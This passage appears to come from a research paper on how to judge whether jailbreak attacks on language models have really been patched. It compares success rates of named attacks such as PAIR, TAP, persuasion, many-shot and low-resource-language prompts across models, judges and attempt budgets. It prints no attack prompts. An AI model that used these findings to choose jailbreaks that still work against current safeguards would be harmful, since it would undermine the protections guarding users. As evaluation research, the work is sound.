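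The success rate fell by more points for the exact text than for close variants, which is consistent with a targeted fix but may only reflect the exact text's higher starting rate. The relative fall was 47.4 points for the exact text, 24.5 for the standard families, and 16.5 under a looser definition of a family. In figures pooled over all the cases, the exact text fell from 86% to 36% and the standard families from 52% to 22%, so each lost about 58% of its original success. A test of close variants should therefore report the starting rates as well as the drops.

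Researchers would apply this design to jailbreaks by testing an attack before and after a suspected fix, on the patched model and on similar models that stayed the same. The February 2024 switch to a new GPT-3.5 snapshot, with GPT-4 as the comparison, came close to this design. But a new snapshot changes far more than one defence, so even a clear difference between the two models would not rule out general hardening as the cause.

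### Are newer models harder to jailbreak in general?

*JailMeter* provides the broadest evidence for general hardening. It found that 11 attacks, compared across 12 Llama and GPT models, tended to succeed less often on the newer ones. The researchers take this as a sign that safety training has improved.

The other explanations could produce much the same trend. To save money and treat the attacks alike, the researchers used Llama 2 or GPT-4o-mini to generate prompts for any attack that needed a model. Prompts tuned to Llama 2 should become less effective on later Llama models even if Meta's safety training had not improved. GPT-4o-mini makes a better test because some GPT models are older than it and some are newer. Poor transfer alone should make its prompts less effective on both older and newer models, while hardening should make them steadily less effective as the models get newer. The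 reported trend is closer to the second pattern, but several of the attacks were already public when the newer models came out, so targeted fixes could also have contributed.

Model size also complicates the trend. The researchers found that small models sometimes resisted a complicated attack only because they couldn't follow its instructions, so a larger successor might look less safe because it is more capable. A researcher could separate this effect from safety training by checking whether the model can do a harmless task in the same format.

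A fresh search against each version gives better evidence, and the newer model isn't always more resistant. Gemma 3 was easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2 in all three of Mitra's runs, and it also answered about twice as many direct requests, which makes poor transfer an unlikely explanation. Mitra suspects that adding image input disrupted the safety training, but other training changes or the model's greater ability could also explain it. Gemma 4 also accepts images, but it was the most resistant of the four.

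Fable 5.1 also did worse than Fable 5 on the attacks that Franco ran against both (8.19% against 2.72%). Part of this gap comes from how often the models replied at all. Fable 5 returned some text in 56% of attempts and Fable 5.1 in 76%, and an empty response can't count as harmful. Among the attempts that got a reply, the rates were much closer for one attack than for the other:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
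|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (search) | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP (one-shot persuasion) | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 thus resisted TAP largely by not replying, while its resistance to persuasion seems to have been real and then largely lost in the next version. A newer helper model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, which weakens the comparison because a stronger attacker would make any target look worse. That effect should have been fairly even across requests, yet TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. Franco trusts the direction of the overall change more than its size.

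An average can also hide new weaknesses. *JevBreak* (2026) tested two versions of the JEV system with attacks meant to make it give wrong answers, using 981 cases that both versions got right when not attacked. The attacks succeeded in 358 cases on the older version and 308 on the newer one, an improvement of 5 percentage points. But in 57 cases, only the newer version failed. Someone who tested only the attacks that had worked on the older version would have missed all 57.

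Some old attacks also keep working even when the model's developer knows the attack well. Two years after Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking, He and Li found that it succeeded on 71% of 80 HarmBench requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on none of those to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A paper that tested only the OpenAI model could easily have described the attack as obsolete.

### A fair test of an old attack

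Researchers should let attacks that can adapt do so on the current model. In earlier results for LAA, which He and Li reproduce under the name SAA, the standard template scored 0% on GPT-4o. A customised template scored 72%, and adding LAA's template-based search raised the rate to 100%. A researcher who replayed only the standard template would have recorded a complete failure.

The same applies to attacks that a filter seems to have blocked. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) used HarmBench to test agents protected by existing guards. A guard that stopped a fixed attack almost every time still failed in about one in three episodes once the attacker could adapt. A near-zero success rate on replay is therefore a reason to run the search again before concluding that the attack has been patched.

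Many old attacks do well when researchers rerun them properly. Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 published attacks and tested them on ten models. Twenty of the attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 50% on six or more of the models. A paper in which every older baseline scores close to zero should explain why, ideally by running a fresh search and including a model on which the baselines still work.

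Researchers have to limit how much they help the old attack. Rerunning its published search with the original settings keeps it the same attack, while writing a new template by hand, as with LAA's customised version, is closer to inventing a variant. Both results are useful, but researchers should report them on separate lines. They should also decide which changes to allow before seeing any results, since it is tempting to stop improving a baseline once the new attack is ahead.

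Replay may be the only option for hand-written prompts like AIM, and for GCG on closed models, because GCG needs access to a model's internals. The results should then be labelled "replayed", with the date and the name of the model the prompts were made for. *RATION* (2026), which tests a defence for AI agents, shows how to report such results. It optimised attacks against its own defence, replayed them on competing ones, and warned that the replayed results were not adaptive tests and might understate how vulnerable the other defences were.

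Testing with a second list of requests also helps. He and Li found that PAIR succeeded against GPT-4o on 2% of 50 AdvBench requests but on 65% of HarmBench requests. The gap may arise partly because different judges scored the two lists and because HarmBench includes milder requests, such as for copyrighted text. OpenAI's safety training may also cover AdvBench especially well, because so many papers use it. In that case, a drop in an old attack's success rate on AdvBench would partly reflect a fix for the requests themselves, and the drop should be smaller on unpublished harmful requests of similar severity.

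## Ruling out differences in judging, attempts and implementation

A re-run attack can score below its published result even if the model hasn't changed. The new test may use a stricter judge, allow fewer attempts or run a faulty copy of the attack. It makes sense to check the judge first, because re-scoring saved responses needs no new queries to the target model, and the attack code last, because faults there usually take longest to find.

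### A drop that looked like a patch

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages, sent the translations to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. The attack success rate was 43% for Scots Gaelic, compared with 1% for the original English requests. They told OpenAI about the attack before publishing the paper.

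A few months later, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the paper's Scots Gaelic example and got nothing useful. A patch almost certainly doesn't explain this, even though OpenAI had known about the attack for months, because Souly and colleagues used the same June 2023 snapshot as the original paper. The March 2023 snapshot, which is older than the attack, gave similar results.

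GPT-4 also didn't refuse. All three responses that Souly and colleagues collected began much like the answer in the original paper, which printed only the start of it. Read in full, the three responses were vague or incoherent and contained no usable instructions.

The standard for success differed. The annotators for Yong and colleagues counted a response as a success if it engaged with the request and stayed on topic, while Souly and colleagues asked whether it would help someone carry out the request. The replication covers only one request, so it can't show how far the 43% would fall under the stricter standard. But it is a good reason to read some complete responses before attributing a drop to a patch. If the model still answers but the answers are poor, the judge is a more likely cause of the drop than a new refusal.

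### How much the judge can change the score

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests. The models' files were fixed, so a vendor's patch can't explain any of the differences. They judged the results in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts every response that contains none of the listed refusal phrases.
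- A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score and counts those above 0.5.
- A Qwen3 model applies the scoring rules from StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built.

StrongREJECT's rules give zero to a refusal and otherwise average two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the response is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

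The judge gives each rating from 1 to 5, which the rules convert to a scale from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted a total above 0.5 as a success. The table shows average ASRs across the three models for five of the attacks.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
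| Rewriting (Takemoto's method) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The low-resource-language attack ranked first of the eight attacks by keyword matching and last by the StrongREJECT rules. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses that the researchers reviewed, the model translated the request back into English without answering it. Keyword matching counted these translations as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

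Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between two attacks. PAIR leads PAP by 29 points under keyword matching and trails it by 32 under the StrongREJECT rules. No judge is always the strictest, since the classifier rejected every DeepInception response but accepted most of the low-resource-language ones.

These figures don't show which judge is right. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge against human labels, and the same model wrote the prompts for PAP, which may have helped that attack. The three methods also differed in how they selected a response when an attack produced several.

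Human labels help show which judges to trust. *JailMeter* compares ten judging methods on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini with no obvious refusals. Human annotators counted a response as a success only if it understood the harmful request and answered it clearly and completely. The share of responses that each judge counted as successes can be calculated from the precision and recall that *JailMeter* reports. The judges below all used GPT-4o mini, with different instructions.

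| Judge | Responses counted as successes | Human-labelled successes it found |
|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakRadar*'s | 92% | 99% |
| Past-Tense's | 42% | 75% |
| HarmBench's prompt | 34% | 81% |
| Human annotators | 22% | – |
| *JailMeter*'s | 22% | 95% |
| StrongREJECT's | 8% | 26% |

A baseline could therefore fall from 92% to 8% with no change in the responses. The human labels follow *JailMeter*'s definition of success, which gives its judge an advantage. The comparison also leaves out the easy cases. *JailbreakRadar*'s judge did far better against human labels in its own team's check, which used GPT-4 Turbo and a different sample. The team used the same judge throughout its fortnightly tests, so a lenient standard would distort the level of the results more than the direction of change.

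StrongREJECT's judge did much better in its developers' study, where five people labelled 1,361 responses. Its average score was 0.01 above the human average on a scale from 0 to 1, while keyword matching was 0.48 too high. The published error rates imply that people rated about three-quarters of those responses completely harmless. A judge that tends to give low scores does well on such a sample but badly on one like *JailMeter*'s, so a judge's accuracy on one collection of responses is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

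The same study compared how people and automated judges ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5. StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Keyword matching's correlation was −0.39, so it tended to rank weaker attacks higher. An old paper that used keyword matching may have overrated its attack, and may also have misidentified the strongest baseline.

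The translation example fits *JailMeter*'s explanation that drops from originally reported rates often come from off-target answers, but *JailMeter* doesn't measure how much of each drop comes from the judge. Its tests also used different target models and regenerated the prompts. Still, Mitra's revised results for Gemma 1 showed that the criterion for success can make that much difference.

Jailbreaks can also make answers worse, which lowers the score only if the judge grades quality. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model further trained to undo its safety training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

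To check whether a change of judge lowered the score, a researcher can score the re-run's responses with both the original paper's judge and the current one. If the original judge gives a score close to the published one, the change of judge is enough to explain the drop. If the original judge is no longer available, the best substitute is to label a sample of responses by hand using the original paper's definition of success.

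### When the judge itself changes

Using a judge with the same name and instructions doesn't rule out differences in judging if a provider serves it through an API, because the provider may change it. Souly and colleagues warn that such changes may make results impossible to reproduce. A change like this may explain Liu's puzzling GPT-4o results, though the proxy may have been at fault instead.

A judge that becomes stricter between two tests lowers the ASR of every attack, which can easily look like general hardening of the target. If the judge becomes stricter only about one style of answer, such as fiction, the drop can look like a targeted fix. A frozen control would reveal the general change in judging, but it might miss the style-specific one if the control rarely answers in that style.

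The remedy is to store every response in full and score the old and new ones with one fixed judge. Suppose judge $J_1$ scored the old responses and judge $J_2$ the new ones. Scoring the old responses again with $J_2$ splits the drop in two:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{old}}^{J_1} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{new}}^{J_2} = \left(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{old}}^{J_1} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{old}}^{J_2}\right) + \left(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{old}}^{J_2} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{new}}^{J_2}\right)$$

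The first bracket is the effect of changing the judge, and the second is the change in the responses. If an attack had a published ASR of 70%, and the new judge scores its old responses at 45% and its new ones at 40%, then 25 of the 30 lost points come from changing the judge. Only the other 5 could come from a patch.

A judge that runs on the researcher's own machine is the safest choice, because nobody else can update it. StrongREJECT includes one that runs on a single graphics card. It is a version of Google's Gemma 2B model, trained on about 15,000 responses that StrongREJECT's larger judge had scored. Its ranking of attacks had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking.

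A fixed judge can still become less accurate over time, because newer models may write answers unlike those it was trained on. Researchers should label a sample from each test date by hand, mixing the responses together and hiding their dates. If the judge agrees with the human labels less often on the new responses, its mistakes may explain part of the apparent drop in attack success. If nobody saved the old responses, this comparison is impossible, and the closest substitute is to repeat the attack on the old model snapshot.

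### Matching attempts and settings

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. With 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. If the original paper allowed 90 attempts and a re-run allowed one, their success rates would differ by about 59 percentage points, although the attack is equally effective in both.

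Direct requests can also succeed through repetition. Llama 2 gave no successful answers to 50 requests when each was asked once. When each was asked 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, half the requests produced at least one success by the StrongREJECT rules, or about 42% by an informal manual reading. A new attack that gets 100 tries should therefore be compared with direct requests that also get 100 tries, because repetition alone can account for much of its score.

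More attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of harmless responses has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one out of 25, if its mistakes are independent. So a paper that allows many attempts and uses a lenient judge can overstate its attack's success by more than either choice would alone.

Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna under different protocols:

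| Attack | Original protocol | ASR | Revised protocol | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | One response per request | 32% | Five responses per request | 66% |
| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |

The rewriting attack went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind under the revised protocol, with the same model, requests and judge. That protocol allowed both attacks up to five responses per request, but an equal limit doesn't by itself make the comparison fair. Each round of rewriting builds on the last, so with only a single search, the attack lost most of its starting points as well as most of its attempts. The experiment can't separate those two effects, and the researchers didn't repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance.

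Combining versions of an attack is another way to add attempts. Yong and colleagues report an ASR of 79% for low-resource languages, counting a request as a success if any of four languages worked. The best single language, Zulu, reached 53%. A researcher who re-ran only the Zulu version and compared the result with the 79% figure would find a drop of about 26 points even if the model had not changed.

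Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures that make such choices visible. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) shows how far the best configuration of an attack is above the average one:

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

A VSM of 0 means every configuration does equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one is highly unusual. *Union Coverage* is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds.

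They tested PAIR on Mistral-7B with three prompt templates released by PAIR's developers and with one, two or three rounds of refinement. The best of the nine configurations had an ASR of 69% and the average was 39.7%, so the VSM is $(69 - 39.7)/69 = 0.425$. Union Coverage was 88%. A paper could therefore report 40%, 69% or 88% for the same attack, depending on which measure its authors chose.

The VSM depends on which configurations go into the average, though. Much of the 0.425 comes from mixing short searches with long ones. If every configuration uses three rounds, the average rises to 59% and the VSM falls to 0.14. Even then, using PAIR's role-play template instead of its best one would lower the ASR from 69% to 53%, which is as large as many drops that a reader might attribute to safety training.

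Maple and colleagues want papers to report both measures alongside the ASR of each configuration. Anyone re-running an attack also needs to match the published configuration exactly before trying others. An attack with nine configurations gets at least nine tries per request, so comparing its Union Coverage with a rival's result from a single configuration would be unfair.

The most informative check is to run each attack with the same number of attempts as the original paper, then with several smaller and larger numbers. If a drop in success rate disappears at the original number, it was caused by a difference in attempts. The target model's temperature, system prompt and maximum response length should also match the original, since each can affect whether the model gives a complete answer.

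### Checking the code

Even with a matching judge and budget, a copy of an attack may leave out something that made the original effective. Fang and colleagues have the broadest evidence on how often this happens. Their system, Jailbreak Foundry, used AI agents to plan, write and audit code for rebuilding 30 attacks, 22 with the help of official code and eight from the attack papers alone. They then tested each rebuilt attack with the original requests and target model, and with the original judge where they could.

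On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 points above the published results. That average is small partly because the positive and negative gaps cancel out. The typical gap was 5.7 points in either direction, and the gaps ranged from 16 points below to 20 above. Six of the 30 attacks differed from their published scores by more than 10 points. A drop of a few points from a published score is therefore weak evidence of a patch, even when the attack was rebuilt carefully.

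Fang and colleagues name the targets only as GPT-4 (nine attacks), GPT-4o (19), GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (one each), without dated snapshots. This limits what a close match between published and rebuilt results can show about patching. PAIR's published ASR on GPT-4 was 62%, and the rebuilt version got 64%. If both tests used the same snapshot, the match shows that the rebuilt version reproduces the original well but gives no information about later fixes. If the second test used a newer snapshot, the match also suggests that PAIR still worked after the update. However, improvements in the rebuilt version could also have offset a partial fix.

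Reproducing an attack's reported result on the original model is most useful when the same code then fails on a newer model, as TAP's did on GPT-5.1, because a coding fault is then unlikely to explain the failure. It doesn't show which of the other possible causes is responsible.

The close match is partly due to selective repairs. Fang and colleagues gave an attack one extra round of repairs if it scored more than 10 points below its published result, but not if it scored too high. The repairs cut the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. The agents had to follow the paper and any official code, which limits how far they could strengthen an attack. Even so, adjusting a copy of an attack until it matches an old score can hide the effect of a real patch.

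One of the six, an attack called ISA, didn't improve. Its published ASR on GPT-4.1 was 72%, and the copy stayed at 56% although its core logic already matched the official code. Fang and colleagues suspect differences in message formatting and other setup details. A patch would have much the same effect, and without a dated snapshot it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Missing code can lower a copy's ASR by far more than 16 points. Fang and colleagues compared copies of five attacks made with and without the official code. The average ASR was 86.3% with it and 66.5% without it. For GTA, a multi-turn attack based on game theory, using the code raised ASR by 48.6 points. Papers often leave out retry rules, default settings and the exact layout of prompts, and a complicated attack can depend on all of them. Some of the five attacks were among those whose copies had beaten their published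 scores by the widest margins, so the average gain may not be typical.

ASR also depends on who or what writes the code. When Fang and colleagues used another model to plan the copy of GTA, the copy's ASR fell from 100% to 46%. A researcher who saw only the weaker copy might easily have concluded that OpenAI had patched against the attack.

Comparing behaviour is a stronger check than comparing scores. Fang and colleagues ran the original and rebuilt versions of Past-Tense on the same three requests. Both versions succeeded on the same two and failed on the third after 20 rewrites. Fang and colleagues also inspected four attacks line by line and found no change to how any of them worked. They present these as spot checks, not as proof for all 30 attacks.

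It also helps to check that two papers mean the same attack by the same name. Fang and colleagues use "AIM" for Alphabet Index Mapping, which disguises requests. The well-known AIM is a role-play prompt, so their 0% on GPT-5.1 is not evidence about that prompt.

The best single test for all these problems is to run the attack on an open-weight model for which the original paper published a score, because the vendor can't have patched the researcher's copy. If the ASR is still below the published score, the cause is the judge, the attempts, the settings or the code, and the result on the served model can't yet count as evidence of a fix. If the score matches, the researcher can use the same code and judge on the served model with much more confidence.

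## Calculating how much of a reported gain comes from the date

Once the judge, attempt budget and code all match, a researcher can work out how much of a new attack's lead over an older one already existed on an earlier version of the model and how much has appeared since. This takes four measurements, one for each attack on each version.

### The formula and an example

Let $S(a,t)$ be the ASR of attack $a$ against the model as it stood at date $t$, with everything else fixed. The new attack's gain over the old one at that date is

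$$G(t) = S(\text{new},t) - S(\text{old},t)$$

Subtracting the gain at an earlier date ("then") from the gain now, and regrouping the terms by attack, gives

$$G(\text{now}) = G(\text{then}) + \left[S(\text{old},\text{then}) - S(\text{old},\text{now})\right] - \left[S(\text{new},\text{then}) - S(\text{new},\text{now})\right]$$

The gain now is therefore the gain at the earlier date plus the *unequal decline*, which is the fall in the old attack's ASR minus the fall in the new attack's ASR.

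In a hypothetical example, the old attack appeared a year before the new one, and the earlier model is the snapshot that was in service when the old attack appeared.

| | Model then | Model now | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| New attack | 82% | 78% | 4 points |
| Gain of the new attack | 2 points | 48 points | |

The new attack now leads by 48 points, and $48 = 2 + 50 - 4$. It led by 2 points on the earlier model, and the other 46 come from the older attack's success rate falling by 50 points while the new attack's fell by 4. A paper with a re-run baseline would report the 48-point lead, while one with a copied baseline would compare the new attack's 78% with the older attack's earlier 80% and report that the new attack was 2 points behind.

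The new attack didn't exist a year ago, so its 82% must be measured by running it today on the old snapshot. The date in the formula is therefore the date of the model, not of the test. The measurement is valid only if the provider hasn't since put a new filter in front of the old snapshot. Re-running the old attack on that snapshot can help check this, since it should still score about 80% if no filter has been added.

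### What it takes to blame the date

The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for any four numbers. But we need further assumptions to conclude that the old attack lost 46 points because the developer had time to respond to it.

Those assumptions come from *difference-in-differences*, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues call the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences (*Difference-in-Differences Designs*, 2025). The basic version compares two groups at two dates, where only one group receives a treatment between the dates. Researchers subtract the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated group. Baker and colleagues use the method to compare death rates in US states that expanded public health insurance with those in states that did not.

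Applying the method to one jailbreak's lead over another is an adaptation, not an established practice in jailbreak research. The old attack is the treated group, and the treatment is the developer's chance to study it. The new attack is the comparison group. The estimate is the old attack's change minus the new attack's change, or $(30-80)-(78-82) = -46$ points. Chen and colleagues used the same method in their Tensor Trust study to compare accounts, not attacks.

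The main assumption is *parallel trends*, which here means that the old attack's ASR would have fallen by 4 points, as the new attack's did, to 76% if the developer had never learned of the old attack. Nobody can observe that 76%, which is why *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls the assumption untestable.

Parallel trends can also hold on one scale and fail on another, as *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) explains. Suppose general hardening halves every attack's ASR. An attack that starts at 80% loses 40 points, and one that starts at 20% loses 10. The formula would show a 30-point difference in decline even though the hardening had the same proportional effect on both. This matters little in the earlier example, because both attacks start near 80%. If the starting rates are far apart, researchers should report the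 proportional falls too.

The method also assumes *no anticipation*, which means that the treatment had no effect before it began (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*). If a private warning led the developer to start blocking the old attack before the earlier snapshot came out, this assumption fails, and both the 80% and the estimate of 46 points are too low. Another assumption is that treating one group doesn't affect the other. If the new attack lost its 4 points to a fix meant for the old one, the old attack lost 50 points to the developer's response, not 46.

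Researchers who have several snapshots from before the old attack's disclosure can check whether the gap between the two attacks was already changing. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences in trend. As an alternative, they describe assuming that any later departure from parallel trends is no larger than the largest earlier one. If the gap had moved by at most 6 points between earlier snapshots, the estimate would range from 40 to 52 points, before allowing for sampling error.

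### How uncertain the figures are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives standard formulas for the uncertainty of model test scores. With $n$ independent requests, a success rate $p$ has a variance of about $p(1-p)/n$. When each cell of the table has its own requests, the variances add up, so a 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\sum_{\text{cells}} \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 independent requests per cell, the results are:

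| Quantity | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gain then | 2 points | ±11 |
| Gain now | 48 points | ±12 |
| Unequal decline | 46 points | ±16 |

The unequal decline has the widest margin because it uses all four cells, but it is still clearly above zero. The 2-point gain on the earlier model is not clearly above zero, since the new attack could have been anywhere from 9 points behind to 13 ahead. Reducing the margin on that gain to 2 points would take about 3,000 requests per cell. A paper with 100 requests could therefore show that most of the lead is recent, but not which attack was stronger on the earlier model.

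In practice, researchers usually send the same requests in all four cells. The results are then not independent, because a request that one attack finds easy is often easy for the other. Miller's formula for a difference between two scores on shared questions is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where $SE$ is a standard error (the square root of the variance) and $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of results. If $r$ is 0.3, the margin on the 48-point gain shrinks from 12 points to 10. If the two attacks tend to succeed on different requests, $r$ is negative and the margin grows.

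A *paired bootstrap* accounts for these correlations without a separate formula for each quantity:

1. Put the results in a table with one row per request and one column for each of the four cells.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some requests appear several times and others not at all. Keep the four results in each row together.
3. Calculate the four ASRs from the drawn rows, then the gain then, the gain now and the unequal decline.
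4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. For each quantity, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses this procedure with 1,000 repetitions to compare training methods. Applying the same draw to every method is essential because separate draws for each cell would discard the pairing.

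If some requests are close variants, step 2 should draw each group of variants as a whole. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test. Pairing is usually impossible with a baseline copied from an older paper, because that paper gives only a total. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test scores, includes unpaired tests for this situation.

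Collecting several responses per request can also narrow the margins of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a model's varying answers to one question and noise from the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of two typical models could detect only differences of at least 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. The reduction may be smaller for jailbreaks. Researchers also need to average the results of the repeated attempts, because counting a request as a success if any attempt works would change the number of attempts allowed per request.

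A paper that compares its attack with many baselines is more likely to find a large gap by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends both pairing and correcting for the number of comparisons. With five baselines, a simple correction is to use 99% intervals instead of 95%.

### When the old snapshot is gone

If the provider has retired the old snapshot, the researcher may still have the old attack's 80% result but can no longer measure the new attack's 82%. The researcher can then proceed in three ways, each based on different assumptions.

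**A frozen control can stand in for the retired snapshot.** The researcher runs both attacks on an open-weight model and assumes that the gap between them is the same as it was on the snapshot. If the new attack led by 5 points on the control, its estimated gain on the snapshot would also be 5 points, and the unequal decline would account for the other 43 points of the reported gain.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. It tested Adaptive and DSN, two attacks developed with access to a model's internals, on six models. The table gives the attacks' single-attempt ASRs.

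| Model | Adaptive | DSN | Lead of Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83.3% | 79.3% | 4 points |
| Llama 2 | 0.1% | 85.7% | −86 points |
| Llama 3 | 84.9% | 18.3% | 67 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 88.0% | 5 points |
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 11.0% | −6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.9% | 1.7% | 10 points |

If GPT-3.5 had been the retired model, using Vicuna as the control would have given an error of less than a point, compared with 90 points for Llama 2 and 62 for Llama 3. A researcher could test a control on other pairs of attacks that have saved results from the retired snapshot. If several plausible controls disagree, it is better not to use any of them.

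A paper can report a lower bound on the date's effect even if the new attack's ASR on the earlier model is missing. The old attack scored 80% on that model and the new one couldn't have scored above 100%, so the new attack led by at most 20 points there. At least 28 of the 48 points must therefore come from unequal decline.

The upper bound on the unequal decline depends on the assumption that the new attack did at least as well on the earlier model as it does now. In that case, its missing ASR was between 78% and 100%, and the unequal decline is between 28 and 50 points. The assumption fails if the earlier model was harder to jailbreak, and in Mitra's tests Gemma 2 was harder to jailbreak than Gemma 3. If the missing ASR had been 60%, the unequal decline would be 68 points, well above the upper bound.

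Bounds can also be too wide to be useful. Suppose the old attack had fallen from 30% to 10% and the new one now scored 58%. The lead would again be 48 points, but without further assumptions the unequal decline could be anywhere from −22 to 78 points.

The same approach works when a paper reports only a range. Takemoto's rewriting method stayed above 80% on the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, where the hand-written prompts scored 77.2%, so it led by 3 to 23 points. By November it led by about 30 points, so unequal decline accounts for between 7 and 27 of those 30.

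**Compare the attacks at equal age.** This option doesn't fill in the missing number. It replaces the question with one about how each attack did a given time after its own publication. If attack $a$ appeared on date $p_a$, the new attack's lead at age $k$ is

$$E(k) = S(\text{new},\,p_{\text{new}}+k) - S(\text{old},\,p_{\text{old}}+k)$$

In the example, the new attack scores 78% at age zero and the old one 80%, so $E(0)$ is −2. Using the copied baseline gave the same figure, because it effectively compares each attack at its own publication date, provided that the requests, judge and attempt budget match.

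Comparing the two attacks at the same age is more useful. The old attack scored 30% a year after publication. If the new one scores 45% at that age, it leads by 15 points, far less than its initial 48-point lead.

Comparing the attacks at equal ages solves the problem of unequal follow-up that Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate with a drug trial. However, patients in a trial are normally treated over the same period, whereas the two attacks are tested on models from different years. If newer models are harder to jailbreak in general, the new attack has the harder test. Developers may also respond faster than they did a year earlier, or pay more attention to one attack than the other. An attack's age should be measured from the private report if there was one. The researcher may have to wait a year for the result.

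### What the calculation can't settle

A targeted fix, poor transfer, or general hardening that happens to hurt the old attack more could each have caused the 46-point decline, and its size alone doesn't show which.

Developers also choose which attacks to fix, which makes the comparison less like an experiment. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) studies how this kind of selection can bias difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer concentrates on attacks that score unusually well on the current snapshot. Some of those attacks will have happened to suit that snapshot and would have done worse on the next one even without a fix. The formula would count that drop as an effect of the developer's response.

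Tuning can inflate the result because researchers usually design an attack against a model available at the time. The old attack may therefore have an advantage on the earlier model, and the new one on the current model. If tuning adds 10 points in each case, it increases the old attack's fall by 10 and reduces the new attack's fall by 10, which accounts for 20 of the 46 points of unequal decline. Mitra's replays between Gemma generations showed that the advantage can be large. Re-optimising both attacks on both models reduces this problem but can't remove the advantage of designing the method itself around one model, so it also helps to test on a model that neither team used during development.

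### Does resistance to fixes count as quality?

Correcting for the date may undervalue an attack that is harder to fix. A company that tests its chatbot every month gets more use from an attack that survives updates. Durability may also indicate that the attack exploits a weakness the developer can't remove with a simple filter. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that whether one drug is better than another may depend on side effects, cost and access as well as patients' survival. By the same reasoning, a researcher can include durability in the definition of a better jailbreak, as long as the paper says so.

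The argument is strongest for methods that can search again after an update. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) presents an automated way to find narrative jailbreaks. It accepts that updates may weaken its specific attack patterns, but says the method's value lies in the systematic search for weaknesses rather than in the particular prompts. If that is right, the ASR after re-optimisation is the fairer measure of durability.

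However, how long an attack keeps working depends partly on factors other than its design. Developers have more reason to block a famous attack than an obscure one, so treating survival as a measure of quality can favor obscure attacks. A weak attack might work for years because no developer thinks it worth blocking.

A new attack's durability also can't be judged before anyone has tried to defend against it. In the example, its ASR is only 4 points lower on the current model than on the earlier one, but the developer didn't know about the attack when building either model. The later test is better evidence. The new attack lost 33 points in its first year (from 78% to 45%) and the old one lost 50, so the new one held up better by 17 points, if the developer tried equally hard to defend against both.

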